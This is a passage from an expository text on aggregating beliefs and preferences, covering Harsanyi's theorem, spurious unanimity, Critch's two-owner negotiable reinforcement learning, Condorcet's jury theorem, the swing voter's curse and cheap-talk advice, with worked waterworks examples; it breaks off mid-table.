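W(*x*) = *w*₁U₁(*x*) + … + *wₙ*U*ₙ*(*x*) + *c*.

Some of these weights could be zero or negative. They can all be positive if the group also prefers one lottery to another whenever at least one member does and no member has the opposite preference.

The proof first shows that the group's expected utility depends only on the members' expected utilities. If each member's expected utility is the same in two lotteries, every member is indifferent between them, so the group is too. If a coin toss decides between two lotteries, each member's expected utility is the average of its values in the two lotteries, and so is the group's. A function that preserves averages in this way is a weighted sum plus a constant.

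If the group instead cares only about the utility of whoever does worst, it can choose an option that every agent likes less. Suppose one option gives Ruth and Sam 4 each, and a second is a coin toss that gives one of them 10 and the other 0. Both agents expect 5 from the toss, so both prefer it. But one of them always ends up with 0, so the group values the toss at 0 and picks the first option.

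The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to the assumption that the group maximizes expected utility. If Ruth and Sam count equally and only one of them can have the 10, Harsanyi's group is indifferent between giving it to Ruth and tossing a coin for it, though many people would think the toss fairer.

### Where the weights come from

The theorem does not determine the weights. With the previous section's utilities for plans A, B and C (Ruth 10, 9, 0; Sam 0, 10, 1; Tara 1, 0, 10), B ranks first under equal weights, C ranks first if Tara's weight is large enough, and A ranks first with weights of 20 for Ruth, 1 for Sam and 10 for Tara. All three results are consistent with Harsanyi's assumptions. The theorem avoids a conflict with Arrow's theorem because it concerns a single profile, and so does not limit how the weights may change when the members' preferences do.

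One way to set the weights is to rescale each agent's utilities to run from 0 to 1. The agents' ranges are already equal, so B wins. Now suppose a supplier offers a plan D, which Ruth and Sam both rate at −10 and Tara at 5. This doubles Ruth's and Sam's ranges, so the rescaling halves the weight of their preferences among A, B and C. The totals become 1.6 for A, 1.95 for B, 2.05 for C and 0.5 for D, so adding D changes the winner from B to C even though D comes last.

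Harsanyi proposed imagining that one had an equal chance of being any member of the group. This gives everybody the same weight, but the person doing the imagining still has to judge whether being Ruth under plan A is better than being Tara under plan C. Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, defends such comparisons using a unit from the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth, the smallest increase in happiness that a person can notice. If Ruth can notice 9 steps between two plans and Tara can notice 30, Tara's preference counts for more. This gives the numbers a meaning, but it also gives more influence to people who notice finer differences, and it is unclear why they should have it.

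Sen and the economist John Weymark raised a different objection, that the sum in the theorem may not be a sum of well-being. Suppose that somebody could measure well-being directly, and that each agent's utility for the purpose of gambles is its square root. Such agents are cautious. They would exchange a coin toss between 0 and 100 units of well-being for a certain 25. The group must choose between these options:

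| | Ruth's well-being | Sam's well-being | Total well-being | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 100 | 0 | 100 | 10 + 0 = 10 |
| Y | 36 | 36 | 72 | 6 + 6 = 12 |

With equal weights, Harsanyi's group chooses Y, while a utilitarian who wants the most well-being chooses X. The theorem therefore supports utilitarianism only under the further assumption that choices among gambles measure well-being. One can reply that there is no other measure of the strength of a preference. The debate has continued, and according to the obituary *Philippe Mongin*, Mongin and Marc Fleurbaey defended the theorem's utilitarian significance in 2016.

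### When beliefs differ as well

Harsanyi's lotteries have probabilities that everybody accepts. The probability of a worn bearing is not like that. Suppose a mechanic has ruled out the motor. Ruth now puts 0.8 on a worn bearing (state *s*) and 0.2 on a bent shaft (state *t*), while Sam's probabilities are the reverse. They have heard each other's reasons, and neither has moved. A bookmaker offers to hold a $1 bet between them for a fee of 10 cents each. If utility is simply money, the bet looks like this:

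| | Worn bearing (*s*) | Bent shaft (*t*) | What the agent expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | +0.9 | −1.1 | 0.8 × 0.9 − 0.2 × 1.1 = +0.5 |
| Sam | −1.1 | +0.9 | −0.2 × 1.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = +0.5 |
| Total | −0.2 | −0.2 | |

Both agents want to bet, so the Pareto condition requires the group to prefer betting. But a group that adds their utilities loses 0.2 whichever part has failed, so it should refuse regardless of what it believes about the pump. Ceron and Vergopoulos (2018), in *Aggregation of Bayesian preferences*, describe this as a conflict between two kinds of dominance, since every member thinks betting is better even though refusing gives higher total utility in every state.

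Changing the weights does not help. If the group counts Ruth's utility double, the bookmaker can halve her stakes, so that she wins 0.45 or loses 0.55. Both agents still expect to gain, and the weighted total is still −0.2 in both states. A similar adjustment works for any positive weights. The group can avoid the problem only by giving one agent no weight and, if the available outcomes are varied enough, also adopting the other agent's beliefs.

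Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) proved a general result of this kind in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*. They showed that a group must copy one member's beliefs if its beliefs depend only on the members' beliefs, its values depend only on the members' values, it adopts any belief that all its members share, and its choices are always Pareto optimal (no alternative would be better for one member without being worse for another).

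The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin proved a related theorem in 1995 without assuming that the group combines beliefs and values separately. He required the members and the group to satisfy Leonard Savage's axioms of rational choice under uncertainty, which imply that each has one set of probabilities and one utility function. If the group follows every unanimous strict preference, its probabilities or its utilities must, under some technical conditions, match a single member's. If the group must also side with a member who has a preference when the others are indifferent, no rule can meet all the requirements.

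These impossibilities require disagreement about both facts and values. If Ruth and Sam had the same probabilities, at least one of them would expect to lose the bet and would turn it down. If they had the same utility function, they could not be on opposite sides of the bet. With a shared utility function, the group could average their probabilities, because an action that is better according to each agent's probabilities is also better according to the average. A team whose members never agree about bearings can therefore satisfy the Pareto condition.

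A common ordering of outcomes is not quite enough, though. Ruth and Sam can rank the plans alike and still disagree about risk, as in the first section, where Ruth chose B for certain and Sam chose a coin toss between A and C. If one arrangement yields B when the bearing is worn and the toss when the shaft is bent, and another does the reverse, both would prefer the first. They would agree for opposite reasons, because Ruth expects it to yield B and Sam expects it to yield the toss.

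### Spurious unanimity

In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997, Mongin (2015) argues that such agreements should not bind the group. In his main example, an international organization offers to build a free bridge between a poor, traditional country and its fast-growing neighbour. Some of the poor country's citizens want the bridge because they expect it to bring in enough foreign goods and people to end a way of life they consider backward. The rest cherish that way of life, and want the bridge because they expect it to bring only a little more convenience. Everyone favours the bridge, but if they agreed about its effects, one of the two groups would probably oppose it.

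Mongin calls this *spurious unanimity*. He argues that a preference alone gives an observer no reason to build anything, so the case for the bridge has to come from the citizens' reasons, which conflict. He concludes that the agreement does not settle the question, not that the organization should refuse. He also separates the Pareto condition from democratic legitimacy. Citizens may be entitled to a project they have all voted for, even if an outside observer has no reason to think it good for them.

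In *Weighing goods*, Broome (1991) rejects the Pareto condition more broadly, as "an ill-begotten hybrid" that derives the general good from what individuals prefer. He thinks one should derive either the general good from what is good for individuals, or what should come about from what they prefer.

Cases like this can arise even when people's beliefs differ only slightly. Suppose Ruth gives a probability of 0.7 to the bearing being worn and Sam gives it 0.6, so both think it more likely than not. Now suppose someone draws a number from 1 to 100 at random, and consider the event that the bearing is worn *and* the number is at most 77. Ruth gives this event a probability of 0.539 and Sam gives it 0.462, so they can bet against each other on it at even odds. Mongin shows that in Savage's framework any difference in probabilities, together with opposite preferences over some pair of outcomes,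 creates infinitely many cases of spurious unanimity.

### Which agreements should count

If requiring the group to follow every unanimous preference causes the trouble, we could require it to follow only some of them. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, argue for this with the example of a duel. Two gentlemen each assign utility 1 to winning, −5 to dying and 0 to not fighting. If each is 85 percent sure of winning, each expects 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.10, so both prefer to fight. Gilboa and his co-authors deny that this agreement justifies the duel, though they do not claim that the example proves it should be stopped.

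Their restricted condition applies only to alternatives for which all members agree on the probability of every outcome. If everybody is indifferent between two such alternatives, the group must be too. They prove that this holds exactly when the group's utilities are a linear combination (a sum with fixed coefficients) of the members' utilities, and its probabilities are a linear combination of the members' probabilities. The result for utilities is Harsanyi's theorem again. The result for probabilities is more surprising, because the condition covers only cases where the members' probabilities already agree.

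The argument begins with an event to which every member gives a probability of one half. Every member is indifferent between winning a prize if the event happens and winning the same prize if it doesn't. The group must therefore be indifferent too, so it also gives the event a probability of one half. Using this and the fact that members can divide events into ever finer parts, Gilboa and colleagues show that the group's probability for any event is a linear function of the members' probabilities. If the coefficients are equal, Ruth and Sam's group gives a worn bearing a probability of 0.5 and refuses the bookmaker's bet. The theorem still allows a dictator, since one member could have all the weight, and ruling this out requires further conditions.

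Averaging can lose information. In another of Mongin's examples, two people each draw a ball from an urn and put it back, without seeing what the other draws. Suppose one ball in ten is white, and both people draw white. Each then gives a probability that the total number of white balls drawn is even. Each thinks the other probably drew black, so both answer 10 percent, and every weighted average of their answers is 10 percent. But someone who hears both answers can work out that both balls were white, so the total is certainly even.

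If the two people could bet together that the number is odd, both would want to and would agree on the probabilities. The restricted condition would count this agreement, and both would lose. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) criticizes the condition for this reason, and adds that a planner who knew enough about the members' beliefs to apply it would already know enough to pool their information.

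Linear averaging also gives different results depending on whether the group averages its members' probabilities before or after they learn something. Suppose Ruth and Sam see evidence that is four times as likely if the bearing is worn. By Bayes' rule, Ruth's probability rises from 0.8 to 0.94 and Sam's from 0.2 to 0.5, so the new average is 0.72. But applying Bayes' rule to the old average, 0.5, gives 0.8. The two calculations agree if the group takes the geometric mean of the odds instead. The agents' odds on a worn bearing are 4 and ¼ before the evidence and 16 and 1 after it, so the group's odds rise from 1 to 4, and its probability from 0.5 to 0.8. In *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, Dietrich (2021) proves that a group that maximizes expected utility and updates by Bayes' rule must combine beliefs geometrically and values linearly, given a minimal Pareto condition and continuity.

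Requiring agreed probabilities also excludes some attractive deals. Suppose a sponsor replaces the bookmaker, and the loser pays only 0.5 while the winner still gets 0.9. The total is now +0.4 in both states, but the restricted condition does not apply directly, because Ruth and Sam disagree about who will win. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, propose counting a unanimous preference if some single belief would justify it for everybody, even if nobody holds that belief. A probability of 0.5 justifies the sponsored bet for both agents. The original bet is justified for Ruth only if the probability of a worn bearing is above 0.55, and for Sam only if it is below 0.45, so no single belief justifies it for both and their agreement doesn't count.

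All these repairs assume that each member has definite probabilities, but people may be willing to commit only to a set of probabilities. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) proves that a counterpart of the Pareto condition can conflict with respecting members' tastes even when everyone has the same set.

### A machine with two owners

An outside observer can dismiss Ruth and Sam's reasons for betting. Two parties negotiating over a machine they will own together may be less willing to dismiss their own reasons, since each can leave the negotiation and build their own machine. Critch (2017) studied this case in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, partly hoping to make it easier for rival countries to share an advanced AI system instead of racing to build separate ones.

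The owners choose a policy for the machine in advance. Each judges the policy by their own beliefs and utility function, and they want it to be Pareto optimal. If the machine can also choose at random among policies, every Pareto-optimal policy maximizes *w*₁E₁[U₁] + *w*₂E₂[U₂] for some weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, where E₁ and E₂ are expected values according to each owner's beliefs. After observations *o*, this means choosing the action *a* that maximizes

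*w*₁P₁(*o*) × E₁[U₁ | *o*, *a*] + *w*₂P₂(*o*) × E₂[U₂ | *o*, *a*].

Here P₁(*o*) and P₂(*o*) are the probabilities the owners gave to those observations in advance, given any earlier actions by the machine. The machine therefore uses each owner's beliefs to judge that owner's interests and gives more weight to the owner whose predictions come true. If both owners have the same beliefs, P₁(*o*) and P₂(*o*) are equal and the relative weights stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

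Critch's proof treats the two owners as two theories about the world. It uses a hidden coin that determines both whose beliefs are correct and whose utility function should be maximized. The weights are the probabilities of the coin's two sides, and the machine updates them by Bayes' rule. Although the coin doesn't exist, the best policy for a machine facing it is also Pareto optimal for the owners.

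In his example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each of them gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake will look red to the robot and 10 percent sure that it will look green, and Bob believes the opposite. They start with weights of 0.5 each. If the cake looks red, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, or 0.9 and 0.1 after rescaling them to add up to 1. The robot's options are then worth:

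| Division | Weighted value after red |
|---|---|
| All to Alice | 0.9 × 30 = 27 |
| Half each | 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 20 = 20 |
| All to Bob | 0.1 × 30 = 3 |

Bob gets the whole cake if it looks green, and Alice gets it otherwise. In advance, each owner expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from this policy, compared with 20 from always splitting the cake.

Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, show that no fixed weights can do this. With a weight between one third and two thirds on Alice, the robot always splits the cake. Above two thirds it always gives Alice everything, and below one third it always gives Bob everything. At exactly one third or two thirds, the robot could break the tie according to the colour, but one of the owners would still expect at most 20.

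The cake example has the same structure as the bookmaker's bet. The winner gets 10 more than from splitting the cake and the loser gets 20 less, so the total falls by 10 whatever the cake's colour. The owners agree only because they have opposite beliefs, so Mongin would call their unanimity spurious, and the deal also fails the No-Betting test. Hylland and Zeckhauser required a group to combine its members' beliefs into one set of probabilities and their values into a separate utility function. The robot satisfies the full Pareto condition because it does not do this. Its approach helps two parties reach a deal, but it is hard to defend as a way of making them better off overall.

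A deal that both parties sign may not last. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a simple version of the machine that moves around a grid. One owner wanted it to reach goal 1 and believed that its moves always succeed. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that each move fails with a probability of 0.2. When moves always succeeded, the agent first headed for goal 2. Each success multiplied the first owner's weight relative to the second's by 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25, so eight successes raised it about sixfold, and the agent then turned towards goal 1. When moves could fail, the first move failed, and the first owner's weight immediately fell to zero because that owner had considered failure impossible.

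Desai and colleagues also estimated how much reward the losing owner would expect at each step. The second owner's estimate stayed high until the agent turned, then dropped sharply. They note that an owner in this position may be tempted to end the cooperation. The experiment used one small grid and simulated owners, so it illustrates the theorem but provides no evidence about whether people would keep to such a deal.

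Pareto optimality doesn't determine the starting weights either. A machine that serves only Alice is Pareto optimal, and Critch relies on bargaining to rule this out. He also assumes that the owners know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Bob had seen something that Alice hadn't, she would want to learn it before betting against him.

Critch also leaves open the problem that owners can gain by lying about their beliefs. Suppose Alice claims that red and green are equally likely. If the cake looks red, the weights are 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for her and 0.05 for Bob, so she still gets all of it. If it looks green, they are 0.25 and 0.45, or about 0.36 and 0.64 after rescaling. Giving Bob everything is now worth 0.64 × 30 ≈ 19.3, less than the 20 from splitting, so Alice gets half. By her real beliefs she expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29 instead of 27, while Bob expects only 18. If Bob makes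 the same false claim, the robot always splits the cake, and they each get 20 instead of 27.

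## Models of voting and advice when some interests conflict

The two owners of Critch's robot could gain by lying about their beliefs. Committee members could also gain by lying when they hold private evidence and want different things, because they use votes and advice both to convey evidence and to influence the result. The oldest model of voting on evidence assumes that members vote only to convey their evidence.

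### Condorcet's jury theorem

Suppose that the waterworks has a board of eleven members, who must choose between two plans, X and Y. Only one of the plans will fix the pump, and at first each is equally likely to be that one. Every member gets a signal that points to the right plan with probability *p*, and votes for the plan it points to. If the number of members *n* is odd, the majority picks the right plan with probability

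P*ₙ* = Σ C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n*−*k*), summed over *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* members out of *n*. With *p* = 0.6, three members are right with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648. Eleven members are right with probability 0.753, and 101 members with probability 0.98. Condorcet's jury theorem, which dates from 1785, is that P*ₙ* rises with *n* and approaches 1 whenever *p* is above one half.

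We can see why by adding two members at a time. Two newcomers change the result only if the existing members split as evenly as an odd number can and both newcomers side with the losers. They may rescue a wrong decision in this way or spoil a right one. The difference between the two probabilities is

C(*n*, (*n* + 1)/2) × [*p*(1 − *p*)]^((*n*+1)/2) × (2*p* − 1),

which is positive if *p* is above one half. Going from three members to five adds 3 × 0.24² × 0.2 ≈ 0.035, so the probability rises from 0.648 to 0.683.

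The theorem has these assumptions:

- *Common values.* All the members want the plan that fixes the pump, so one answer is right for the whole group.
- *Independence.* Once we know which plan is right, one member's mistake tells us nothing about another's. Eleven members who read the same faulty gauge are no more reliable than one, and AI systems built on the same model may share mistakes in a similar way.
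- *Competence.* Each signal is right more than half the time. If *p* is 0.4, a board of eleven is right only 25 percent of the time, and enlarging it makes things worse.
- *Sincerity.* Everybody votes for the option that their own signal favours.

### Five partisans among eleven

Now suppose five of the eleven members are partisans for X, perhaps because they own shares in the company that sells it. They vote for X whatever the evidence shows, while the other six, the independents, still want whichever plan works. "Right" now means right for the independents, since the partisans would never call Y the right choice.

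X starts with five votes and needs one more. Suppose the six independents vote according to their signals. If X is the right plan, it loses only if all six signals are wrong, so the group is right with probability 1 − 0.4⁶, or 99.6 percent. If Y is the right plan, it wins only if all six signals are right, which happens with probability 0.6⁶, or 4.7 percent. The average is 52.1 percent, which is little better than a coin toss and worse than the 60 percent any one independent would achieve alone.

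The independents can improve on this by having some of their number vote for Y regardless of their signals:

| Independents who always vote Y | Right if X is right | Right if Y is right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.6% | 4.7% | 52.1% |
| 2 | 97.4% | 13.0% | 55.2% |
| 4 | 84.0% | 36.0% | 60.0% |
| 5 | 60.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |

In the last row, five independents cancel the five partisans and the sixth decides alone. Discarding five signals helps the group because voting on them did harm under a rule that gave X a head start. The gain is clearer in a larger group. With five partisans and sixteen independents who all vote on their signals, the group is right 98.1 percent of the time if X is right and 32.9 percent if Y is, an average of 65.5 percent. If five independents cancel the partisans, the other eleven form Condorcet's original board, and the group is right 75.3 percent of the time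 whichever option is right.

This requires the independents to agree in advance on who gives up their vote. If the original six cannot agree, each could vote Y after a Y signal and vote X only a third of the time after an X signal. The group's decision is then right about 58 percent of the time on average. If the six can talk, they can pool their signals, toss a coin if these split evenly, and all vote the same way, which makes the decision right 68.3 percent of the time. But they must know who the partisans are, because a partisan who joined the discussion would always report an X signal.

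### The swing voter's curse

Nobody can assign roles like this in a large electorate, but *The Swing Voter's Curse* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1995) showed that voters who think carefully about when their vote matters will offset the partisans' votes anyway.

The simplest example has no partisans. Voters choose between the status quo and an alternative whose cost is either high or low. They all prefer the status quo if the cost is high and the alternative if it is low. At least one voter knows the cost. The others think it is high with probability 0.9, so voting for the status quo looks like their obvious choice.

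Suppose that all the uninformed voters vote for the status quo. One uninformed voter's choice then affects the result only if some other people have voted for the alternative. Only informed voters would do that, and only if the cost is low. So whenever an uninformed vote for the status quo changes the result, it produces the wrong result. But if all the uninformed voters switched to the alternative, each of them would want to switch back. They do best to abstain and leave the decision to informed voters, even though voting is free and they feel 90 percent sure of the answer.

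The name comes from the winner's curse in auctions. If several companies each bid their own estimate of an oil lease's value, the highest estimate wins, and it is probably too high. A sensible bidder therefore asks what must be true if its bid wins, just as a sensible voter asks what must be true if the other votes are tied or one vote apart.

The full model adds partisans on both sides. Let *p₀* and *p₁* be the expected shares of partisans for candidates 0 and 1, let *pᵢ* be the share of independents, and let *q* be the probability that a voter knows the true state. If candidate 0 has more partisans and there are enough uninformed independents to make up the difference, then in a large electorate each uninformed independent votes for candidate 1 with probability

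(*p₀* − *p₁*) ÷ [*pᵢ*(1 − *q*)]

and otherwise abstains. In Feddersen and Pesendorfer's numerical example, 36 percent of voters are partisans for candidate 0, 28 percent are partisans for candidate 1, and 36 percent are independents, of whom one in ten is informed. The uninformed independents make up 32.4 percent of the electorate. About a quarter of them, or 8 percent of the electorate, vote for candidate 1 and level the score at 36 to 36. The remaining 24.4 percent stay out. The informed independents, who are only 3.6 percent of the electorate, then decide the election in favour of whichever candidate suits the true state.

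The prior probability of each state does not appear in the formula. In a large electorate, uninformed independents may vote for a candidate they think is probably worse because that candidate has fewer partisans. If there are too few uninformed independents to offset the difference in partisans, they all vote for that candidate.

In the model, the winner of a large election is almost always the candidate who would have won if everybody had known the state, except when the number of independents exactly equals the difference in size between the two groups of partisans. Most later work uses this standard, called *full-information equivalence*, instead of Condorcet's "right answer", because voters who want different things have no single right answer. The standard is modest, since an election also meets it when partisans for candidate 0 outnumber everybody else and candidate 0 wins with or without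 information.

Feddersen and Pesendorfer wanted to explain why people who have gone to vote leave parts of the ballot blank. In Illinois in 1994, 3,106,566 people voted for governor but only 2,144,200 voted on an amendment to the state constitution, although the amendment came first on the ballot. Neither the effort of getting to the polls nor fatigue from filling in the ballot can explain this gap. Their model's explanation is that poorly informed voters abstain to leave the decision to better-informed ones, which also fits the observation that better-educated people vote more. However, people might have skipped the amendment because it bored them, and turnout figures cannot distinguish between these two motives. *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory* (2009) tested the model's predictions under controlled conditions and largely supported them.

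### Sincere voting can fail even with a common aim

This kind of reasoning does not require partisans. Austen-Smith and Banks (1996), in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, pointed out that most proofs of the theorem assume that people vote sincerely. They showed that sincere voting is generally not a *Nash equilibrium*, even when all voters want the same thing. In a Nash equilibrium, nobody can gain by changing only their own strategy.

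In one example, Ruth, Sam and Tara all want to repair whichever part has failed, and the bearing and the shaft are equally likely to have failed. Each runs a separate test, which points to the bearing with probability 0.9 if the bearing is worn and 0.4 if the shaft is bent. If Ruth's test points to the bearing, the bearing is 69 percent likely to be the failed part, so a sincere Ruth votes to repair it.

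But her vote matters only if Sam and Tara disagree. They disagree with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18 if the bearing is worn and 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48 if the shaft is bent, so a disagreement is itself evidence for the shaft. Adding her own test, Ruth should compare 0.18 × 0.9 = 0.162 with 0.48 × 0.4 = 0.192. The bearing is then only 46 percent likely, and she should vote for the shaft whatever her test shows:

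| Arrangement | Right if bearing worn | Right if shaft bent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority rule, all vote sincerely | 97.2% | 64.8% | 81.0% |
| Majority rule, Ruth always votes "shaft" | 81.0% | 84.0% | 82.5% |
| "Bearing" needs all three votes, all vote sincerely | 72.9% | 93.6% | 83.3% |

Ruth's insincere vote helps Sam and Tara as much as it helps her. The problem is that majority rule gives too much weight to a test that often wrongly points to the bearing. If the group requires a unanimous vote for the bearing, sincere voting becomes an equilibrium and all three signals count, without any change in the members' aims.

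When strategic voters share a common aim, any set of voting strategies that gives the group its best chance of being right must be an equilibrium. If one member could gain by departing from it, the whole group's chance would rise, which is impossible because that chance was already the highest available. Such an equilibrium therefore always exists, though the members may not find it. The economist Andrew McLennan published this argument in 1998. It fails once the members have separate utility functions.

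### Evidence that moves everyone the same way

Voters with quite different preferences can still pool their information. Suppose five members of a waterworks vote on whether to replace an old pump. Uma would replace it if the chance of a breakdown this year were above 20 percent, Sam above 30, Tara above 50, Ruth above 70 and Victor above 90. They disagree when the chance is between 20 and 90 percent. But signs of wear make all five more inclined to replace it, and signs of good condition make them less inclined. If everyone knew the true chance, Tara, the median member, would decide the vote.

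Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1997), in *Voting Behavior and Information Aggregation in Elections With Private Information*, studied large two-candidate elections of this type. People like Uma and Victor vote the same way whatever their private evidence, and the fraction of voters whose vote depends on that evidence falls to zero as the electorate grows. The election still produces the result it would have with full information, because the number of voters who respond to their evidence becomes large. For instance, 0.1 percent of ten million voters is 10,000 people, enough for the jury theorem to apply.

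The responsive voters are those near the margin, and the voting rule determines where the margin is. If a candidate needs 60 percent to win, in equilibrium they get very close to 60 percent, so a close result does not indicate that the voters lacked evidence.

The theorem assumes that voters know the distribution of preferences in the electorate. If they are uncertain about it, the election result generally fails to reflect their information, plausibly because they cannot tell whether a near-tie means that the evidence is balanced or that the electorate has unusual tastes. *The Swing Voter's Curse with Adversarial Preferences* (Kim and Fey, 2005) lists other failures that occur without any deep conflict. In a model by Ronny Razin, voters also use their votes to send a message to the winner, and in one by César Martinelli, acquiring evidence is too burdensome for enough voters to do it.

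### Evidence that moves people in opposite directions

The same fact can be good news for one group of voters and bad news for another. Bhattacharya's 2007 draft *Preference Monotonicity and Information Aggregation in Elections* gives the example of an isolated country voting on whether to open itself to trade. Trade will expand either industry or agriculture, whichever has the comparative advantage, and shrink the other, but nobody is sure which one that is. Evidence that industry has the advantage makes industrial workers want to open to trade and farmers want to stay closed, and evidence that agriculture has it has the opposite effect.

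Kim and Fey call these voters' preferences *adversarial*. They also mention political scientist Adam Meirowitz's example of an open primary in which a party's own members want the most qualified candidate, while voters from the rival party cross over to pick the least qualified. Both groups value the same evidence about competence but use it in opposite ways.

In Kim and Fey's model, even a very large election can produce the wrong result. The table restates one of their numerical examples in terms of the trade vote. A tenth of the voters know that industry has the advantage, and the rest think agriculture is more likely to have it.

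| Voters | Share | How they vote | How they would vote if all knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partisans against joining | 30% | Out | Out |
| Partisans for joining | 1% | Join | Join |
| Informed industrial workers | 3.5% | Join | Join |
| Uninformed industrial workers | 31.5% | 1.6% out, the rest abstain | Join |
| Informed farmers | 3.4% | Out | Out |
| Uninformed farmers | 30.6% | Join | Out |
| Result | | Join wins, 35.1% to 35.0% | Out wins, 64% to 36% |

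The country joins even though 64 percent of its voters would oppose joining if they knew the facts, and none of them can gain by changing their own vote. The race is about equally close whichever sector has the advantage, so voters can infer little about the facts from a tie. Even if their vote matters, agriculture is still slightly more likely to have the advantage. Uninformed farmers would gain from trade if it does, so they vote to join. Uninformed industrial workers mostly abstain because they do better leaving the decision to the informed voters, who include slightly more industrial workers than farmers.

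Here a majority would rather stay out whichever sector has the advantage, because either the farmers or the industrial workers always join the partisans in opposing membership. Kim and Fey show that the dissatisfied majority in such an equilibrium can be as large as two thirds of voters.

The same electorate, however, has a second, bad equilibrium, in which the uninformed farmers vote to stay out, the uninformed industrial workers vote to join, and staying out wins easily. The theory gives no reason to expect one equilibrium more than the other. The bad equilibrium disappears if enough people know the facts. With these numbers, the threshold is 1 − 0.29 ÷ 0.34, so raising the informed share from 10 percent to just under 15 percent is enough. It also disappears if the two groups of partisans are nearly equal in size. When there are no farmers, the model reduces to Feddersen and Pesendorfer's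 and produces the same equilibria. This is useful confirmation because Bahar Leventoglu had found an error in their original paper, and Fey and Kim (2000) set out to address it in a comment with the same title, *The Swing Voter's Curse*.

Bhattacharya (2013), the published version of the 2007 draft, gives a more general condition. If any change in beliefs about the facts makes a randomly chosen voter more likely to switch towards one option than away from it, large elections deliver the full-information result under any voting rule. If preferences violate this condition, then large classes of voting rules have equilibria that very probably produce a different result. The condition is slightly weaker than requiring everybody to move in the same direction, since a few people can move the other way if more people move with the evidence at every point.

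The qualifier "at every point" matters because only voters who are close to indifferent respond to new evidence. Suppose industrial workers outnumber farmers, but most workers have already made up their minds while many farmers are wavering. Evidence that joining would favor industry then turns more farmers against joining than it persuades workers to support it, so the vote for joining falls when more of the country would benefit from it.

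The 2007 draft also shows how often this could arise. Suppose that voters and candidates have positions on a line from −1 to 1, the incumbent is at 0, and the challenger is at either −0.8 or −0.4. Each voter prefers the nearer candidate. Voters to the left of −0.4 support the challenger in both cases, and those to the right of −0.2 support the incumbent in both. Only the voters in between switch, and they all prefer the challenger only if the challenger is at −0.4, so the election pools their information. But if the challenger is at either −0.4 or 0.4, left-wing and right-wing voters switch in opposite directions, and the election is no longer guaranteed to pool their information. *Condorcet Jury Theorem in a Spatial Model of Elections* (Bhattacharya 2021) allows the positions of both options to be uncertain, and the result again depends on whether one of them lies on the same side of the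 other in both states.

With two issues, the favourable case almost never occurs. For example, the incumbent might be at (0, 0), the centre of a square running from −1 to 1 on each issue, and the challenger at either (−0.5, 0) or (0, 0.5). If the voters' favourite positions are spread evenly over the square, 23 percent of voters want the challenger only at the first position and another 23 percent only at the second. In his draft, Bhattacharya finds opposed groups like these whenever the two possible positions lie in different directions from the incumbent and the range of voters is wide enough. He concludes that the favourable case depends on whether people think elections are about one main issue or several. Majority voting on preferences has the same weakness, as in the example of choosing pumps and inspections together.

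These results concern what can happen in equilibrium in very large electorates. They show that elections are not guaranteed to pool voters' information, but not that real elections often fail to do so. In *Full Information Equivalence in Large Elections*, Barelli, Bhattacharya and Siga (2022) extend the analysis to more than two options and a large family of scoring rules, and again find that the information can be pooled only in some environments.

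### Advice from someone with an interest

A vote conveys little information, so a group might prefer to let its best-informed member explain the facts. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) presents the standard model of what happens when that member wants a different outcome from the others. An informed sender gives a message to a receiver, who then chooses an action that affects them both. The receiver cannot check the message, and sending it does not directly change either party's payoff, so economists call this *cheap talk*.

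Suppose Sam has inspected a pump and Ruth must decide how much to spend on it. If Ruth knew the pump's condition, she would want to spend *m*, in units of $100,000. Only Sam knows *m*. Ruth thinks it equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. If she spends *y*, her utility is −(*y* − *m*)². Sam worries more about outages and always wants to spend *b* more than she would, so his utility is −(*y* − *m* − *b*)². Both know *b*, the bias.

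If Ruth believed any figure that Sam gave her, he would add *b* to the true one. She would then subtract *b*, so he would add more, and no exact figure could be credible. Sobel and Crawford prove that in every equilibrium the sender in effect reports only which of several intervals *m* lies in. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist and supplied a correct one.)

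We can work out the intervals for this example. When Ruth hears an interval, she spends its midpoint. If *aⱼ* is the boundary between two intervals, then at *m* = *aⱼ* Sam must be indifferent between the two messages, so the spending he wants, *aⱼ* + *b*, must lie halfway between the two midpoints:

*aⱼ* + *b* = ½ × [(*aⱼ₋₁* + *aⱼ*)/2 + (*aⱼ* + *aⱼ₊₁*)/2].

Rearranging gives

*aⱼ₊₁* − *aⱼ* = (*aⱼ* − *aⱼ₋₁*) + 4*b*,

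so each interval is longer than the one below it by 4*b*. If there are *N* intervals and the lowest has length *L*, the lengths add up to *NL* + 2*bN*(*N* − 1), which must equal 1. Since *L* has to be positive, *N* intervals are possible only if 2*bN*(*N* − 1) is less than 1.

Now let Sam want to spend $5,000 more than Ruth, so that *b* = 1/20. The condition becomes *N*(*N* − 1) < 10, which allows three intervals but not four. Their lengths are 2/15, 5/15 and 8/15:

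| Sam's message | What the pump needs | What Ruth spends |
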